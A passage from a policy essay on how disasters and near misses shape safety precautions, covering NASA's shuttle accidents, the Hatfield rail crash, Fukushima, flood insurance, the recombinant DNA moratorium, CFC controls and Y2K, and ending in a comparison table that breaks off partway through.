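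### September 11 and Hatfield

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes over the next 12 months with the average for earlier years and estimated that about 1,600 more people had died because of the switch, about six times the number of people on the four hijacked planes. Later researchers found that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast and suggested that stress had made people drive worse, so avoiding planes may explain only part of the increase.

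Travelers in September 2001 could not know whether more attacks would follow. But road safety researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if terrorists had caused a disaster on the scale of September 11 about once a month. Driving instead of flying on long trips was therefore a mistake even for someone who expected several more attacks.

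Those travelers made their own choices, but a safety mandate can also lead people to drive instead of fly. Congress required airports to screen all checked baggage by the end of 2002. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that the inconvenience reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent and led to more than 100 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The screening may still have been worthwhile if it prevented a bombing, but whether it did is very hard to know. The road deaths were a predictable result of making short flights slower.

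In Britain, a similar problem followed a much smaller accident. On October 17, 2000, a cracked rail broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack, the private company that owned the tracks, had known the rail was damaged, and a replacement had been lying beside the line for months. Railtrack did not have good records of where else such cracks might be, and over the next few months it imposed more than 1,000 emergency speed restrictions across the country, some as low as 20 miles an hour. Journeys took hours longer, and many passengers stopped taking the train.

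Rail travel in the year after April 2000 was roughly 2 billion passenger-kilometers below its earlier trend. If half of that moved to cars, at about three deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, the extra driving would have killed about three people, nearly as many as the Hatfield crash. This estimate is rough, and motorways are safer than the average road. But to offset those deaths, the restrictions would have had to prevent a crash almost as deadly, even before counting the time lost by millions of passengers.

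Some restrictions were necessary, because inspectors found many more cracked rails. But Railtrack could not tell which lines were dangerous, so it slowed far more trains than it needed to. The disruption cost the company hundreds of millions of pounds, and the government put it into administration, a form of bankruptcy, a year after the crash.

### What made overreaction likely

Railtrack and Japan both knew how to shut things down but had no way of deciding when it was safe to start again. Japan's emergency plans covered only about 10 kilometers around a nuclear plant and gave hospitals little help with a longer evacuation. Japan also had no trusted standard for restarting reactors until more than two years after the accident. With preparation, officials could have left frail patients indoors until proper transport was available, and Railtrack could have slowed only the trains on damaged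 track.

*Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert agencies that can investigate a crisis and propose reforms, so that governments do not have to create such agencies under pressure. This would probably have helped in Japan. Germany is a harder case, because it already had a reactor safety commission, and the government closed the reactors even though the commission's findings were fairly reassuring. The German government also had a plan ready, which was to abandon nuclear power. Having a plan ready makes the response to a crisis faster, but the plan may address a different problem.

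Nuclear accidents and terrorism also frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) points out that plane and train accidents provoke more emotion than road accidents, which kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, because road deaths are scattered. Deaths from pollution are scattered too, and a doctor can rarely attribute a patient's death to a particular coal plant, whereas everyone could see the explosions at Fukushima. A politician who keeps a reactor open will be blamed if there is an accident, but one who replaces it with coal probably won't be blamed for the deaths from pollution.

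Governments could have estimated the harm in advance. Researchers already knew a good deal about how coal smoke affects health, and Japanese officials could see what imported fuel would cost. But the first detailed studies of the deaths from these policies appeared about eight years after the accident, when most of the decisions were hard to reverse. In 2011 Germany's government gave a special ethics commission eight weeks to advise on the phase-out, enough time to roughly estimate the deaths from burning more coal.

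## The space shuttle and the decline of safety spending between accidents

NASA, the American space agency, is easier to study than offshore drilling companies, whose precautions slipped by an amount nobody can measure in the years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and the shuttle Columbia in February 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard, and official investigators published a great deal about its budgets, staffing and decisions. Unlike a private firm under a safety mandate, NASA both flew the shuttle and checked its safety, and Congress and the White House set its budget. But it had much the same reasons as a company to spend less on precautions once flights were going well.

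NASA's safety effort had already declined once by the time of the Challenger accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule in 1967, Congress created an outside safety panel and made NASA set up separate safety offices. In 1986 the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that this once thorough program had become ineffective. Safety professionals cited in the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) blamed complacency, politics and budget cuts.

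The shuttle officially became "operational" in 1982, after four test flights, and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. The safety staff shrank at the Marshall center in Alabama, which was responsible for the booster rockets. In 1983 the shuttle program's managers stopped requiring NASA's centers to report most flight safety problems to them. By 1986 NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

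### What NASA added after Challenger

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) cites an estimate that the recovery cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. President Reagan stopped NASA from launching private satellites, which relieved some of the pressure to fly often. NASA also gave crews a way to bail out during a controlled glide. It moved management of the program to its headquarters in Washington because the field centers had kept problems to themselves.

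The Rogers Commission also wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each center kept its own safety staff, who got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. The General Accounting Office objected to this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place in 2003. NASA therefore never made its safety offices fully independent, so their lack of independence was not the result of a reform being gradually abandoned.

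### The cuts of the 1990s

In early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, NASA announced that it would try to cut the program's costs by 3 to 5 percent a year. The Cold War was ending, and with it the main political reason for sending people into space, but NASA's leaders kept their ambitious plans, including a space station that went far over budget. From 1994, the White House budget office made NASA cover the station's overruns from its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large program.

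The shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade before the Columbia accident, while NASA's whole budget lost 13 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the inspection figures in this table.

| | Early 1990s | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shuttle workers, including contractors | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 | −42% |
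| NASA employees on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 | −55% |
| Headquarters staff on the shuttle | 120 (1993) | 12 | −90% |
| Government inspection points at Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 | −72% |
| Contractor inspections at Marshall | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 | −44% |

In October 1996 NASA handed most of the shuttle's daily operation, including many inspections, to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, but it also kept 35 percent of any money it saved. NASA's employees moved from checking the work directly, which the agency called "oversight", to reviewing the contractor's data and auditing its performance, which it called "insight". At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where workers prepared the shuttle for launch, NASA cut its required inspections by more than 80 percent.

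NASA also moved management of the shuttle program back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, undoing one of the main changes made after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program from headquarters, warned that this was a safety issue and resigned. By 2003 one safety official at Johnson represented the center, the program and headquarters, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

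Two close calls on a Columbia flight in July 1999 partly reversed the decline before the accident. One was a short circuit that shut down two engine controllers. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, ordered an independent review, which warned in March 2000 about "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA stopped its staff cuts and began hiring. Yearly spending on shuttle upgrades, which had fallen from $455 million in 1994 to $175 million in 1999, rose to $380 million in 2002. But NASA soon cut its five-year plan for upgrades by a third to pay for rising operating costs.

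### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. She argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision had looked reasonable in light of the one before it. Many people had assumed that the managers broke the rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan later advised the Columbia investigators.

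The shuttle's boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers found the first eroded ring, they calculated that a ring could lose that much rubber and still seal the joint, so NASA kept flying. After that, they treated similar erosion on later flights as expected, and when the damage got worse, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

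In the first nine flights, inspectors found only one damaged ring in the main booster joints. From the tenth flight on, they found damage after more than half of the missions. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody at NASA analyzed the trend, although a quality manager later admitted that the data "just jumps off the page at you". NASA's main remedy, testing the seals at a higher pressure, probably made the problem worse because the test blew holes in the putty meant to shield the rings from hot gas.

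On a flight in April 1985, an O-ring in the booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, though engineers had predicted at most 0.070. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center recorded this as a formal reason not to launch the next six flights, but did not tell the program's managers, and the flights went ahead. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that NASA minimized the joint problems in briefings and reports as they multiplied.

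The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended on a call with NASA that the launch be delayed because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. They had no test data on how cold affected erosion of the seals in the booster joints, because that work had been a low priority. NASA expected them to prove that a launch would be unsafe. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. A joint failed the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

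The foam strikes followed the same course. Insulating foam was not supposed to come off the shuttle's large external fuel tank, but some may have come off on every flight. One section of the foam, a ramp near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank, lost pieces on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles always needed some repair after landing, so NASA came to treat foam damage as a maintenance issue. Managers called it "in-family", meaning they had seen similar damage before.

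In October 2002 a large piece of the foam ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this loss a lower priority than earlier ones from the ramp and put off the deadline for a fix until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam struck its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. They estimated the damage with a computer model designed for debris one four-hundredth the size of the foam. Columbia broke up over Texas on its way home.

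The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison worked only in hindsight, because someone playing roulette knows he might die, whereas NASA's managers believed each flight was safe. If the board was right, punishing people who break rules would not have prevented either accident.

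It is harder to show that the budget cuts caused the second accident, the loss of Columbia. NASA had been getting used to foam strikes for 22 years, starting well before the cuts, and the lapses in inspection at Kennedy had nothing to do with the accident. Staff changes are a more plausible link. Boeing had just moved the damage analysis from California to Houston, and NASA had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's final flight was the first on which the Houston team worked without guidance from the California engineers. Managers were also hurrying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the space station. We can be confident that safety effort fell, and the board was convinced that this contributed to the accident, but NASA might well have ignored the foam even with more funding.

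### Rasmussen's three limits

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in 1997. He pictured an organization moving within three limits: it goes broke if it spends too much, its staff cannot do the work if it asks too much of them, and it has an accident if it takes too many risks. Managers avoid the financial limit by looking for savings, and workers avoid the workload limit by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both kinds of change tend to move the organization toward an accident.

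People can tell from the accounts and their own tiredness when they are near the first two limits, cost and workload, but they often cannot tell how close they are to an accident. Backup systems make this harder, because when one layer fails and another holds, work goes on as usual. NASA's engineers tolerated erosion of the first O-ring partly because they wrongly believed that a second ring would hold. Safety campaigns counter the drift toward an accident, but only while someone keeps them up. Rasmussen thought that accidents such as Bhopal came more from this drift under competitive pressure than from a coincidence of separate failures.

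This describes NASA in the 1990s well, but it is qualitative and fits almost any accident after the fact. Goldin could not have used it to determine which cut went too far.

### What 50 safe flights can tell you

NASA's managers could easily have believed that they were nowhere near the limit, because the shuttle flew 87 times in a row between the two accidents without a disaster. Suppose that the true chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 on each flight. The chance of 50 safe flights in a row is then

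0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so a program this dangerous would have a clean record after 50 flights about 61 percent of the time. If the true chance were only 1 in 1,000, the figure would be 0.999^50, or about 95 percent. A manager who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should, after 50 safe flights, still give the more dangerous one a probability of 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.95), or about 39 percent. Ruling it out with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 safe flights in a row. At the shuttle's usual six flights a year, that is half a century.

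Now suppose the manager saves money in a way that doubles the risk, to 1 in 50. The chance of 50 safe flights falls to 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. So more than a third of the time, his decision would be followed by roughly eight years without an accident, even though it had doubled the risk.

The shuttle's record up to and including Columbia was two losses in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. At that rate, a run of 87 safe flights would happen about one time in five. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1989 that if the shuttle were 98 percent reliable, there was an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. In September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had cut the risk by more than a factor of five, but there had been too few flights to confirm this.

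Near misses are much better evidence of risk than safe landings, because they are more common than accidents. Fifty flights might well pass without an accident, but the ramp would shed foam on about five of them.

### Floods and fading memory

Two shuttle accidents are a small sample, and NASA is an unusual organization. Flood insurance provides much more data on whether people relax after a disaster. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared American communities before and after 643 floods that led to presidential disaster declarations. The federal government sets the price of flood insurance and does not raise it after a home floods, so changes in sales should mostly reflect changes in how worried people are.

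The share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9 percent after a flood, then declined steadily. Within nine years the effect was no longer detectable. Another flood led to the same rise and fall. In places that had not flooded but shared a television market with a place that had, the increase was about a third as large.

Most communities have flood records going back decades, so one more flood adds little information. On that view, the rise in insurance coverage after a flood is strange, and the later decline only returns people to where they started. But most economists think people start with too little insurance. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of properties exposed to floods have none.

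The decline could come from residents forgetting the flood or from people who remember it moving away, and Gallagher could not fully separate the two. Insurance fell faster in growing communities, so newcomers probably play some part. An organization can also forget past accidents when people leave. NASA's total workforce shrank by a quarter in the 1990s, largely through early retirement and buyouts, and a hiring freeze left few younger engineers to learn from the people who were leaving.

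### Airlines and submarines

Commercial aviation has been much better at staying vigilant. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

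In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began paying for a national system to collect such reports. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA to run the system. NASA's staff remove the names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in more than two million reports.

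From February 2009 to January 2025, no large American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Near-miss reporting contributed to this record, but better engines, collision warning equipment and simulator training deserve much of the credit. A fatal crash could still bring new rules, but airlines make millions of flights a year, and the constant supply of near misses can remind people of the danger without anyone dying.

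Safety reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. NASA had a similar problem. It had an anonymous system for raising safety concerns about the shuttle, but the Columbia investigators found that people in the program seldom reported hazards and that dissent rarely reached senior managers.

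The shuttle flew too rarely for NASA to rely on statistics as airlines do, so the Navy's submarines are a closer comparison. The Navy lost the submarine Thresher in 1963 and within two months began a program called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding. It lost another, the Scorpion, in 1968, but none at sea over the next 35 years. Under SUBSAFE, a manager short of time or money cannot waive a safety requirement without approval from separate engineers responsible for it. At NASA, the shuttle program controlled its own waivers. By 2003 it had granted 3,233 of them for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third had gone ten years without review.

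From 1996, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program also taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its own people, while NASA made no comparable use of the accident in training its engineers. But the Navy's funding for submarine safety was relatively well protected from budget cuts, an advantage that would be hard to give every dangerous industry.

### Was some of the decline sensible?

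A safety program can also shrink because it was too big. After Challenger, NASA added so many layers of inspection that by 1991 some people thought it had overreacted. The National Academy of Public Administration, an outside adviser, found in 1994 that the early savings, about 21 percent of operating costs, had come mainly from efficiencies and consolidation. Simply restoring the 1988 inspections would have wasted money. Even the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought Kennedy's list of required inspections included redundant ones, though it also omitted many critical items.

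The later cuts are harder to defend. In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early space flights, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed considerably less government oversight. The shuttle had made about 40 successful flights since Challenger, far too few to show that it was mature and reliable. NASA's outside safety panel replied that "mature" smacked of complacency. With the program also facing a five-year budget gap of $2.5 billion, an internal review found that 5,900 more jobs could be cut without any loss of safety. By 2000 NASA's leaders had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far.

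A reasonable test is whether someone who doesn't benefit from the savings has examined how each cut affects risk. Inspection results alone can make inspections look pointless even when they find problems. Between October 2000 and March 2003, Kennedy's inspectors formally rejected work only 20 times in 141,127 inspections, but managers had discouraged them from rejecting work and told them to settle problems informally with the contractor, which left no record.

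The Columbia investigators did not expect NASA's new caution to last. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported that they had no confidence in flying the shuttle for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". They wanted an independent engineering authority, paid directly by headquarters, with sole power to grant waivers. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle before retiring the fleet in 2011, but there was about a two-in-three chance of that even at the old accident rate.

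## Costly precautions taken before any disaster

NASA found it hard to keep paying for safety even after a disaster, but between the 1970s and the 1990s, biologists, chemical companies and almost every large organization with a computer took costly precautions against harms that, as far as anyone knew, had not killed anyone. These cases are a better test than Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide of the claim that deaths must come first, because she relied on a law that an earlier disaster had prompted.

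### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine genes from a monkey virus called SV40 with other DNA and put the result into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object. Berg put off inserting the DNA into E. coli. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because one of the viruses in use might turn out to cause human cancer.

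Polio vaccine had already caused something like a near miss. Around 1960, researchers found the monkey virus SV40 in some lots of the vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Several million people had received contaminated vaccine, but scientists who reviewed the evidence in 1973 saw no sign of extra cancers.

By then a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports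 that everyone observed it.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Some safeguards were physical, such as specially equipped laboratories, and others were biological, using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped launch the moratorium.

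The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, though most companies chose to comply (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Congress considered making rules for everyone, and a committee in each chamber approved a bill, but neither bill reached the floor.

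Scientists feared both what they might create and what outsiders might do to them. On the third evening at Asilomar, a law professor described the lawsuits that could follow an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of their research. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, thinks this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. They only partly succeeded, because their public warning alarmed other people, and they spent years in hearings and town meetings defending research that few outsiders had worried about before.

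### What the DNA rules cost

The rules mainly delayed research. Some experiments required high-containment laboratories, which were scarce, and others had to wait. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee for this research, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set the field back by two or three years at most. Even that could be a large loss if every subsequent drug was also delayed by two years. The rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary, because they restricted some of the experiments that would have measured the risk.

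The evidence of harm was the weakest of any case in this section. Nobody had made a dangerous organism, and nobody has since shown that the technique poses any special danger. But given what scientists knew in 1975, the guidelines were probably not an overreaction, because officials could relax them later but could not recall a bacterium that had spread through the population.

The NIH's clearer mistake was to issue the 1976 guidelines without a procedure for changing them. It added one in December 1978, when it first relaxed the rules substantially. After that it loosened them quickly. In July 1981 the NIH exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which scientists used in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA experiments. That spring, David Baltimore, an organizer of Asilomar, had proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The advisory committee refused, but it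 loosened them again in 1982.

This was a much healthier rollback than NASA's, because the NIH relaxed its rules after researchers had learned more about the hazard.

### The ozone layer before and after the hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nontoxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were drifting up to the stratosphere, where they would break down and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer and crop damage. This was only a theory, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

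The CFC industry asked for two or three years for more research. DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity, warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. But in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer companies soon followed. Oregon banned the sprays, and federal agencies then phased out most of them nationally. In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban. The ban made very little difference to shoppers, because other propellants worked about as well.

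In 1980 EPA proposed to extend the controls to other uses, such as refrigeration, where replacing CFCs was much harder, but the proposal failed. Within three years the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration was unsympathetic, and the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

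In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were the cause. The ozone hole had no victims but otherwise fit the description of a focusing event, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger "even if it was not a scientific one".

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control these chemicals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, the schedule was a freeze, then a 20 percent cut, then another 30 percent by mid-1999. Almost immediately after the signing, aircraft measurements over Antarctica provided strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. Negotiators had therefore agreed to halve the use of a valuable product before scientists had settled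 the cause of the hole that alarmed them. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent in the northern hemisphere. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) reports that the Protocol has halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

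Ozone is therefore a mixed case. People gave up spray cans because of a theory, but governments adopted the expensive controls only after a frightening discovery.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

In September 1986, a year before the treaty, DuPont announced that it supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but it acknowledged that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. It estimated that substitutes could be ready in about five years, given the incentives.

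DuPont had commercial reasons to want a limit on CFCs. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, partly because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies knew how to make them. No customer would pay that much while the old chemicals were available, so the market for substitutes depended on regulation. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and a treaty would bind its European competitors as well.

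The higher price of CFC substitutes mattered less to customers than it might seem. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4 percent. A bigger worry was that existing equipment would become useless, but a gradual phase-out largely avoided this.

DuPont executives said they had simply followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week in March 1988 when they decided to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical, since DuPont had already moved toward substitutes in 1986. But profit cannot be the whole explanation either, because CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, when DuPont was organizing the opposition to EPA's proposal. Between 1980 and 1986, the ozone hole revived the threat of regulation, and DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing production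 would seriously deplete the ozone layer. Once the company thought some regulation was coming, self-interest led it to support the treaty.

DuPont profited less from the switch to substitutes than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers, who had bought the most profitable CFC to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or found they could skip cleaning.

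### The Year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Nobody knew how many payments, power stations or telephone networks would fail. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimates that Americans spent about $100 billion preventing such failures, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $320 billion to $500 billion. The American figure alone is more than 100 times what the government expected its 2016 offshore well rule to cost over ten years.

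Hardly any of this spending came from a safety mandate. The Senate committee thought there was too little time for new regulation, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators. Congress mostly tried to make repairs easier by giving federal agencies $3.35 billion in emergency money, protecting companies that shared information in good faith, and discouraging frivolous lawsuits.

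Organizations paid for year-2000 repairs because they would suffer the failures themselves and because the date was fixed. Managers could not keep postponing the work, as they can with most precautions, and a lack of failures in 1998 was no evidence that systems would work in 2000. Companies also checked the businesses they relied on. Banks assessed telephone companies, and telephone companies assessed electric utilities.

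Programmers could test ordinary software for the year 2000 problem by setting a clock forward, so the evidence of harm was strong. The evidence was poor for the chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower, but organizations had been spending on the problem for years by then.

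### Did countries that spent little do as well?

Hundreds of Y2K problems were reported in January 2000, including late Medicare payments and double billing by credit card companies, but none were serious. Skeptics soon pointed out that other countries had spent far less on preparation and had also been fine. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* names Russia, China and small African nations. Italy and Spain are stronger examples, because they were rich countries with plenty of computers.

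Defenders of the spending have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee adds that late starters borrowed diagnostic tools and experience from the United States, that multinational companies repaired their own operations abroad, and that some organizations set their clocks back. Official reports also omitted problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on an international website, though reliable news services had found many.

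These explanations are plausible, but the people offering them had not predicted the outcome they were explaining. In February 1999 the same Senate committee had warned that the worst effects might be abroad, where preparations lagged. It also reported that half of small and medium-sized American businesses had not yet addressed the problem. Many of these businesses must have rushed their preparations or done very little, and there was no wave of failures among them either.

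The low spenders' success is better evidence that many organizations could have fixed minor systems after they failed than that everyone could have waited. If no country had started early, there would have been no tools to borrow. According to Computerworld, the research firm International Data Corporation estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, a little over a fifth of the firm's estimate of total spending, and one of its analysts attributed part of the excess to hype.

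$100 billion was roughly 1 percent of annual U.S. output. In 1998 people could reasonably fear that unrepaired computers could do that much damage, so the effort as a whole was probably not an overreaction, even if the spending on chips and standby staff went too far. The committee reached a similar conclusion, but it had spent two years urging people to prepare. Nearly a decade later, Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* found that no public, private or academic body had properly investigated the question.

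### Nuclear weapons before Hiroshima

Some people who want early limits on AI point out, correctly, that governments understood the enormous danger of nuclear weapons before seeing it demonstrated. In March 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. By the first test, in July 1945, the United States had spent about $2 billion on the basis of such calculations.

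The Manhattan Project was costly and came before any nuclear disaster, but its money went into building the weapon. Governments feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so understanding the danger made them hurry. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control with the Soviet Union before anyone used a bomb, and they rejected the idea. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago warned of an arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited area, but the United States bombed Hiroshima two months later.

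Serious proposals for international control of nuclear weapons came in 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they failed largely because of disputes over inspections and who would disarm first. The first treaty to limit nuclear testing dates from 1963. By then, fallout from an American test had fatally poisoned a Japanese fisherman, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war. Governments did ban nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, before any country had stationed one there, but they gave up little because missiles on the ground could already hit the same targets.

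The nuclear case shows that leaders can take a theoretical danger seriously enough to spend heavily because of it. It is poor evidence that they will accept restraint, especially when a rival might not.

### Conditions for acting early

Early action is easier when few people have to agree. Most of the biologists who worked with recombinant DNA knew one another and depended on the same few funders, and there were fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. Millions of organizations had to make Year 2000 repairs, but they did not need to agree, because each was mainly protecting itself.

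The burden of each precaution was also limited. Biologists could continue their experiments with weakened bacteria, CFC producers had partly developed substitutes, and the Year 2000 repairs were a one-time expense with an end date. When EPA proposed wider CFC controls in 1980, before anyone had a good substitute for CFCs in refrigeration, the proposal failed.

Measurable evidence seems to matter more as the precaution becomes more expensive. Scientists paused experiments for seven months because of a risk nobody could measure. Governments wanted at least an observed hole in the ozone layer before cutting a major industry's output. But good evidence is not enough. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate change would be much harder to address than ozone depletion, because the costs would be concentrated and the benefits widely spread.

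In all three cases, many of the people who bore the burden of the precautions also expected to gain from them. Biologists hoped to keep control of their own field, DuPont hoped to sell a more profitable product, and companies with old software wanted to stay in business. By contrast, a safety mandate usually makes an industry pay to protect strangers. The aerosol ban is the closest example of a government imposing a real loss on an unwilling industry before anyone had observed harm, but the industry's largest customers had already begun to leave.

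So deaths are not always needed to prompt costly precautions. But these three cases were chosen because people did act, so they are a poor guide to how often early warnings succeed. No legislature in these cases forced a large and lasting cost on companies that expected only to lose by it.

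## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The deadliest disasters did not produce the fastest or the most expensive rules. The table below lists Japan and Germany separately because they reacted so differently to Fukushima.

| Disaster | Deaths | Months to first binding rule | Proposal already pending? | Who imposed the cost | Fit to the cause | Cost relative to sales or income | Later rollback |
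|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 | 8 | Yes, but without the key section | Congress | Close | No estimate, probably small | Little; Congress tightened it in 1962 |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Over 10,000 babies harmed, few of them American | 11 | Yes, mainly about prices | Congress | Partial | 5–10% of drug spending (Peltzman, disputed) | Law stands, but officials have eased the standard of proof |
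| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | 14 | Only in small part | Agency | Mostly close | 2–3% of nuclear electricity sales | Stricter test for new backfits from 1985 |
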